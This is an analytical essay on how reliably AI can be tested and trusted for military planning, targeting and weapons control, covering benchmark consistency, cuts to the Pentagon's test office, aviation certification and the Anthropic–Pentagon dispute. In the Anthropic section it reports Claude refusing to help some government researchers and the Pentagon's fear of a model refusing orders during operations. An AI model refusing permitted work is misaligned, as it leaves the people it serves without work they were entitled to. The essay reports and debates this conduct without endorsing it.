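Repeated testing can show the difference between what a model can do at least once in several tries and what it does every time. In the xiangqi test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38.7% of the cases at least once in three tries but only 5.9% all three times. The higher figure is relevant to a planner who can check each answer and keep the good one, but an officer who asks once and acts on the reply needs to know the lower one.

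Leading models also fail some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and for every group they could produce a right answer within four tries. When they had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

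The score is not an error rate for everyday use, because the test leaves out questions that all five models from the spring answered correctly. Each group began with a question that at least one of them had answered wrongly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual tasks by cause. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the failures, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A second vision-language model is therefore a doubtful check on the first one's reading of a drone image.

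### The Pentagon's test office

US weapons go through two kinds of test. Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specifications. Operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, check whether it would be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO. The armed services run most of these tests, but since 1983 an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has overseen them for major programmes and reported to the defence secretary and Congress.

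The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests, and further tests after a system changes, but it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. In December 2024 the Pentagon also issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Less than six months later, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant work that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. The Pentagon also cancelled all the office's work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre that supported it, according to CBS News' *Layoffs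 loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since examined the results for Congress. The table uses figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), along with totals and ratios calculated from them.

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
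| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Posts for cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The workload per post fell from 5.8 programmes to 3.8 after the office regained 15 posts and stopped overseeing about a third of its programmes. Without the reduction in programmes, it would be 5.9, about twice the level before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults had grown. The cancelled contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office's director, however, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. Neither side is neutral, since staff have an interest in a larger office and the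 director works for the secretary who shrank it. GAO's audit covers weapons in general, so it doesn't show how well anyone tested AI.

Congress responded in the defence law for fiscal year 2026 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In August 2026 members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that this was not happening. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), states that the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. It gives the original number of civilian posts as 126, more than the audit's table supports. It also states that in February the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 rapid-prototyping and rapid-fielding efforts. Test staff told GAO that the services could use this faster route to avoid operational tests, which is a particular concern for AI because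 armies want it quickly.

### The comparison with aviation

Civil aviation has a much stricter standard. For large passenger aircraft, regulators require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through tests alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish failure rates this low for software.

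Aviation relies heavily on evidence about how engineers built the aircraft. They use parts with known failure rates and add independent backups. For the most critical software, they must trace each piece of code to a written requirement and show that the tests exercised every decision in it. This approach works poorly for a trained classifier. Its code is mostly a repeated series of multiplications, so a single picture may exercise nearly all of it. The classifier's behavior depends on its weights, which nobody wrote to meet a requirement.

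Some of aviation's safety practices carry over to military AI. An army can require a fresh assessment after each change, collect reports of near misses and have outsiders investigate accidents. It can also constrain a model with a small conventional program that engineers can verify. Such a program can keep a drone inside a permitted area, but it can't tell whether the vehicle below is a launcher.

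Certification can fail even in civil aviation, where the environment changes slowly and no adversary alters it to defeat the aircraft. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX with flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But a target detector is good enough for an army if it makes fewer or less harmful errors than analysts would without it, even if it fails more than once in a billion hours. Testers should therefore measure the analysts' errors too.

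### Learning by fielding early

Supporters of early fielding can point to Maven, whose developers learned in Ukraine that its models could not recognise objects in snow. Forces that waited for a perfect test set would have learned this later. A long trial has little value if the supplier replaces the model before the trial ends. Delay also leads to deaths when troops go without a tool that would have warned them or when an enemy adopts one first.

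Use in war produces little reliable feedback, which weakens this case. If 1 in 1,000 of a tool's recommendations is wrong, a headquarters that acts on 1,000 a day should expect about one wrongful strike a day, and may never learn which one it was. Missed targets are even harder to count, because nobody investigates a vehicle that the software never flagged. Staff may also start to depend on a tool before anyone knows its error rate, which makes the tool difficult to withdraw.

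An army can get much of the benefit at lower risk by running a new model alongside its existing analysts and recording the output without acting on it. A brigade whose drones film 500 different vehicles a day would collect 30,000 cases in 60 days, under real conditions and against a real enemy. Someone would then have to identify each vehicle, including a sample of those the model ignored, which is slow work. Stadelmann and colleagues suggest starting earlier, in training centres where soldiers practise with the system and learn when it fails. In December 2025, GAO similarly advised the Pentagon to test quickly and repeatedly and to involve testers from the start of a programme. According to the letter to Hegseth, the department had acted on none of the audit's 13 recommendations by August.

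## Temporary engineering problems or lasting features

Tests measure how often a system fails now, but they can't show whether the failures will become rarer as developers improve their models or are inherent to the technology. People who agree that today's models are unreliable still disagree about this, and therefore about which military uses to allow in the meantime.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

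On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company would not supply its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI is "today" not reliable enough for such weapons, but that these weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept.

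Amodei argues that a fully autonomous weapon has nobody to catch its mistakes, that today's models make too many, and that a supplier should not knowingly endanger troops and civilians. The argument depends on how many mistakes are too many, but he gives no error rate that would be low enough. His use of the word "today" and his offer of joint research imply that he thinks engineers may solve the problem.

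The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It holds that a supplier should not restrict what the law allows, and that a model that might refuse an order during an operation could cost lives. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which lets it keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies on classified systems, including Google and xAI, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

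In August a judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges cited Claude's refusals to help some government researchers and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. They held that a product can be a risk even if its maker means no harm. Anthropic had by then resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk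 Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Amodei and the Pentagon both worry about reliability, but Amodei fears a weapon that attacks the wrong target, while the Pentagon fears a tool that stops working when troops need it. Refusing on policy grounds is different from abstaining because of uncertainty, but both leave an officer without an answer.

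"Any lawful use" also includes a reliability standard, because a weapon that often fails to tell military targets from civilians breaks the law of war, whatever the contract allows. The remaining dispute is about who decides whether a system is reliable enough. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

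The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic forbids. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. In his statement, Amodei lists two much narrower exceptions and describes Claude as already widely used for operational planning.

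Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the quarrel over companies' red lines is a distraction from the inaccuracy of generative AI (models that produce text or images). She says these models are often right only about half the time. Her objection is a strong one, because a ban on full autonomy would not stop a hurried officer from approving a false report. But no single percentage describes the technology's accuracy, because leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

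### The argument from statistical learning

Stadelmann and colleagues give a more general reason to expect errors. A trained model outputs whatever is most likely given its training data, and a likely answer can be false in a particular case. They add that the model does not detect when this has happened, and that some military decisions cannot be reversed. They conclude that the people using AI must understand how it fails, be able to check its output independently and have the power to stop, but not that armies should avoid AI.

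They illustrate the mechanism with a curve fitted to a few points. Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x*², and a very simple model joins its training points with straight lines. Its last two points are (4, 16) and (8, 64). At *x* = 6, the model gives 40 instead of 36. If it extends the same line to *x* = 12, it gives 112 instead of 144. The output doesn't indicate that the second number is much further off than the first.

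The example also shows that learning from data need not fail outside the data. A model limited to parabolas would recover the whole curve from three exact points, including its value at *x* = 12. Engineers often know the right kind of curve for a missile's flight, but nobody knows it for an enemy's plans or a village's loyalties, so the argument is much stronger for those.

A language model made a similar mistake when a user described a surgeon as a boy's father and asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because the question resembled a well-known riddle about the assumption that surgeons are men. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a targeting system making the same kind of mistake about a site that looks like past enemy depots but has since become a civilian supply centre. A person who knew the area might notice the change,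 but people don't always do so. At Minab, several layers of human reviewers accepted an outdated label on a school.

The crucial premise is that a model can't detect its own errors. Stadelmann and colleagues overstate it when they write that AI systems report any result with optimistic confidence, since some current language models decline most questions they can't answer. The premise is much better supported for unfamiliar conditions. When the sensor changed, for example, the Air Force's missile detector was usually wrong but still confident.

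They accept that staff can't check everything and recommend checking anomalies, borderline cases and irreversible decisions. But staff can only check an anomaly if someone or something has recognised it first. In another of their examples, a system trained to flag sudden changes never flags a slow shift in an enemy's movements, so staff who checked only flagged items would miss it too.

Stadelmann and colleagues also want teams and AI systems to train together in special centres, so that soldiers learn when to distrust the system and the system adapts to its users. This is worth trying, but it conflicts with the need for thorough tests, because a system that changes after every exercise must be tested again each time. They acknowledge that building models that can learn continually remains an open research problem.

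### Cummings's moratorium

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in her 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* for a moratorium on generative AI that controls, directs or guides weapons, even as an assistive tool. She reasons that combat requires judgement under great uncertainty, that generative AI hallucinates unpredictably, and that weapons move too fast for a supervisor to catch the error. The moratorium would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have physical test ranges.

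Much of her evidence is out of date. It comes largely from GPT-4, a 2023 model that could plan a sequence of tasks on its own in about 12% of attempts and a route across a grid in 10%. She also cites poor results in mathematics, which are no longer typical of leading models. Figures from an early product can't show that the weakness is permanent.

Another part of the case equates unpredictability with randomness. Cummings writes that neural networks give different outputs each time, even for the same input. Many language models do, but developers can turn off most of that randomness. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same label every time, even if the label is wrong. An army needs to know which inputs will cause errors, and it can't learn that by repeating a test on one input.

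The most important claim is therefore that nobody can predict hallucinations, but prediction is a matter of degree. Partial predictors already exist, such as consistency checks and classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a warning tool flags 45 of those along with 95 correct answers. The 860 unflagged answers then include 5 errors, an error rate of 0.6% compared with 5% for the full set. Cummings doesn't specify how good a predictor must be. An error rate of 0.6% may be excellent for a supply report but far too high for a weapon that fires without review. The tool would also have to keep working in new terrain and against an enemy who studies it.

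In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. They said the sign was a ruse to hide a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute what the plant was. Cummings uses the case to argue that such decisions require expert judgement, which AI lacks. But the experts' judgement didn't settle the question either, so the case shows mainly that the evidence was poor.

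In February 2026, Cummings argued in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that AI in weapons should be strictly tested rather than banned outright, because the same technology also runs household devices and aircraft route planners. Her opposition to bans is compatible with a moratorium if it applies only to generative AI and ends when her conditions are met. She accepts that hallucination cannot be fully eliminated and asks only for a way to predict it, which she treats as a solvable problem. If shadows in tunnels made a car detect objects that weren't there, for example, engineers could fit brighter headlights.

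The strongest objection she raises to her own position is that such systems can't mature without exposure to the real world. Developers didn't learn how often self-driving cars brake for obstacles that aren't there until the cars were on public roads. She proposes test ranges as the answer, and they would reveal many such faults. But a range can't reproduce a determined enemy, although hired attackers can imitate one.

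### Scope, data and irreducible uncertainty

Probasco and colleagues start with the task rather than the technology, recommending that commanders ask how well defined a system's job is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its users will understand the output. They find nothing inherently wrong with using language models in decision support.

A tool that calculates what ground a sniper could see from a given spot has a clear scope, and testers can check it over its whole range. Some companies instead advertise a "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to vehicles. Users will keep giving such an assistant new tasks, some of which nobody has tested.

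The same reasoning applies to data. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of measurements and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. A model that forecasts uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases and no physical laws to go on. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* similarly argues that machines may replace human decision-makers where problems are well defined and data plentiful, which is rare in war.

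Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues compare it to a coin toss. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, an observer can estimate the chance of heads to within about one percentage point but will still be wrong about half of all future tosses. Similarly, if an enemy moves launchers on 70% of nights with the same observable conditions, no forecast for those nights can be right more than 70% of the time, and a model that assigns 95% probability to its forecasts must be overconfident.

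How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information available. An intercepted order could reveal the enemy's plan for tonight and remove the uncertainty. An enemy can also add uncertainty, for example by rolling a die to choose among three routes, in which case the best possible forecaster is right one time in three. A more capable model might make better use of the available clues, but it can't make up for missing ones.

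Probasco and colleagues recommend wording that makes this visible. "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" sounds like knowledge of the future, whereas "unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs" may lead an officer to ask how many cases there were. If it was 9 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The argument for this middle course is that a system deserves trust only within a tested scope backed by relevant data, and that commanders can keep its use within that scope. The second claim is more doubtful. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel used Lavender and Gospel with extensive oversight before October 2023, then changed its policy and relied on them much more heavily. A policy change can remove the safeguard even if the software stays the same. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* therefore recommends examinations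 for operators involved in lethal decisions, regular recertification of units, and an officer in each unit responsible for reporting AI failures.

A later CSET paper, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), applies the framework to work other than targeting. It proposes decision-support systems for resupplying artillery with ammunition and for planning air operations, which now takes 72 hours. The paper finds that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Ammunition resupply fits the framework well because an army can count its own shells and would soon notice a wrong delivery. Air planning is a harder case because it includes choosing targets and matching weapons to them.

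*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats some risks as inherent in machine learning but identifies possible benefits in uses such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, provided that people keep control of nuclear decisions. A lasting flaw in the technology is therefore not enough to rule out every use, even in a nuclear arsenal.

### Theorems and benchmark progress

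Cummings cites researchers who consider hallucination an unavoidable product of statistical text prediction. The theorems by Kalai and colleagues guarantee errors in models that have completed only the first stage of training. A fielded system can also search documents, decline to answer or hand a calculation to ordinary software, so the guaranteed error rate doesn't carry over to it. A system can also avoid falsehoods by rarely answering, but this doesn't show that anyone can build one that is both safe and useful in a headquarters. The British cyber centre's argument about prompt injection is similarly limited, because it rules out guaranteed protection but doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed.

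Optimists make a different leap when they point to rapid progress on hard problems and infer that reliability will follow. Suppose a model solves a mathematical problem in 10% of attempts, and software can check each proof. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

The researcher can check each attempt, discard the failures and keep the proof that works. An officer who asks once whether a valley is clear, with no such check, is relying on a model that is right 10% of the time. Developers can therefore get impressive results from a system that is usually wrong, provided its answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. Most decisions to attack meet neither condition.

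Still, some progress carries over to the failures that worry armies, as better models have become more willing to abstain and harder to hijack with hidden instructions. For a buyer, the most useful evidence is the trend in the relevant failure under realistic conditions. A model's record in mathematics, or GPT-4's in route planning, is weak evidence of how well a model will read conflicting patrol reports.

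### The comparison with human error

People also make terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Requiring a machine to be flawless sets a standard no army has met, and rejecting a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists could lead to avoidable deaths.

Comparing human and machine error rates can justify a system only if someone has measured both on the same task, which armies seldom do in public. Even then, a lower error rate may not be enough. Suppose analysts propose 50 targets a day and get 5% wrong, while a machine proposes 1,000 and gets 1% wrong. The machine's error rate is one-fifth of the analysts', but it produces 10 wrong targets a day instead of 2.5. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much the additional attacks achieve, which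 error rates don't measure.

Crash figures for self-driving cars show how easily such comparisons go wrong. In California data from 2023, Cummings attributes 50% of self-driving cars' crashes to possible false detections, in which the car brakes suddenly and the vehicle behind hits it. Human drivers are hit from behind in only about 30% of their crashes, and she calls the difference a cause for concern. But these are shares of crashes, not crashes per kilometre. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. If self-driving cars are also hit from behind 30 times over that distance but have only 30 other crashes, the share rises to 50% even though they crash less often and brake no worse. Her earlier paper also attributes only about twice as many crashes to false detections as to missed ones, which would put false detections at about 20% of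 crashes.

Cummings points out that every company running self-driving cars relies on remote human operators. Their record therefore reflects software and people working together, and is weak evidence of how the software would do alone. Human analysts check Maven's labels, so its record likewise can't justify a weapon that selects its own targets.

Stadelmann and colleagues stress that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. This calls for caution, since staff may not expect a machine's strangest errors, but it is also a reason to combine the two, since each may catch what the other misses. Staff would get the full benefit only if they resolved every disagreement correctly, and the experiments on automation bias show that people often defer to the machine instead.

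The comparison also leaves out responsibility. Someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill will not change their mind because a machine has a lower error rate. Stadelmann and colleagues value the human capacity for mercy, which accuracy tests don't measure. This objection would remain even if every engineering problem were solved, but it applies to delegating the decision to kill, not to using a tool that counts shells.

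### Unsafe parts in a safe system

Cummings argues that generative AI remains too dangerous even inside a larger weapon-control system. If she means that a system can't be safer than its least reliable part, the argument fails, because engineers routinely add independent checks that stop a part's failure from causing harm. If a model chose the wrong target 5% of the time and a simple, verified program blocked 98% of those choices, only 0.1% of all choices would lead to a wrongful attack.

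The difficulty is that the program can block only what its rules describe. It can reject a target outside a permitted area but can't recognise a school inside it. If 40% of the model's errors are of a kind the program can't detect, the rate of wrongful attacks becomes

0.05 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.02) = 2.1%

which is about 20 times as high. A safe system made of unsafe parts is therefore possible where people can write down in advance what must not happen. A stretch of open sea with no civilian ships is a better candidate than a city.

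Armed forces have long accepted automatic attack in narrow conditions. As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, the US air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically as early as the 1980s, if their operators switched that function on. Both systems used hand-written expert rules rather than rules learned from data. A Patriot battery still shot down a British jet in 2003, so a narrow task and readable rules do not guarantee that a system will attack only the right targets.

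### When the opponent's tools improve too

Snow doesn't adapt to a better classifier. If developers train a model to find launchers under white branches, the army keeps most of the gain. An enemy who hides launchers on purpose will respond, and then the result depends on both sides' tools. In a simple illustrative formula, the chance that a deception succeeds is

a / (a + d)

where *a* is the strength of the deceiver's tools and *d* that of the defender's. If *a* is 1 and *d* is 4, one deception in five succeeds. If both sides' tools become ten times as strong, the rate is still one in five. But if only the deceiver improves, it rises to 10/14, or 71%. Greater capability may thus bring no lasting security against an opponent and still be necessary to avoid falling behind. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's hurry.

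Real contests are less symmetrical, because the enemy can practise on a copy of a fielded model between updates, while the defender can add a heat sensor or radar that a disguise made for cameras may not fool. New sources of evidence therefore help where a better model given the same pictures may not.

Greater capability can also make a force more predictable. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that rival armies relying on similar AI would in effect share one adviser. An enemy with the same commercial model could describe the situation to it and see which plan it recommends. A commander can reduce this risk by treating the model's first suggestion as the one the enemy expects.

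People also use a system differently as it improves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect effective human oversight to narrow as decision-support systems become more capable. If a model's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while its output grows from 100 recommendations a day to 2,000, wrong recommendations double from 5 to 10 a day, and staff have far less time to check each recommendation.

### Evidence and permitted uses

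Each position implies something about which uses to allow now, and new evidence could weaken it or meet its conditions.

| Position | Evidence that should change it | Uses it supports now |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: not reliable enough today | Trials against skilled opponents in which autonomous weapons attack wrong targets less often than trained troops do | Intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and partly autonomous weapons |
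| Pentagon: any lawful use | Records showing that suppliers' restrictions would have prevented wrongful attacks without endangering operations | Whatever the law permits |
| Stadelmann and colleagues: errors belong to the method | Models that recognise their own errors in unfamiliar conditions | Advice to trained staff who can check it and pause |
| Cummings: hallucinations are unpredictable | A method that predicts them, confirmed in physical tests | Office work, but no generative AI in the control or targeting of weapons |
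| Probasco and colleagues: match the scope to the data | Units regularly using tools outside their tested scope, despite training and certification | Narrow, tested tools with relevant data |

The evidence in the first two rows would have to come largely from armed forces. The Pentagon could publish the share of Maven's identifications in the war with Iran that were wrong, or run an autonomous system alongside its crews without letting it fire. Outside researchers can do more to test whether models detect their own errors, since they need only access to a model and unfamiliar data. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a study of US Army command systems, describes the central challenge as deciding when commanders should trust a machine's conclusions. That decision requires error rates for particular tasks, which can't be obtained from a general theory of learning or a promise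 of progress.

The parties agree more about present uses than about the nature of the technology, and none of them rules out AI for ammunition planning. The Pentagon wants no contractual limit on full autonomy, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In practice, the parties disagree most about language models that help choose targets for a person to approve. Amodei's two exceptions do not exclude this use, Stadelmann and colleagues would allow it only with real checks, and Cummings would stop it until someone can predict when the models will invent things.
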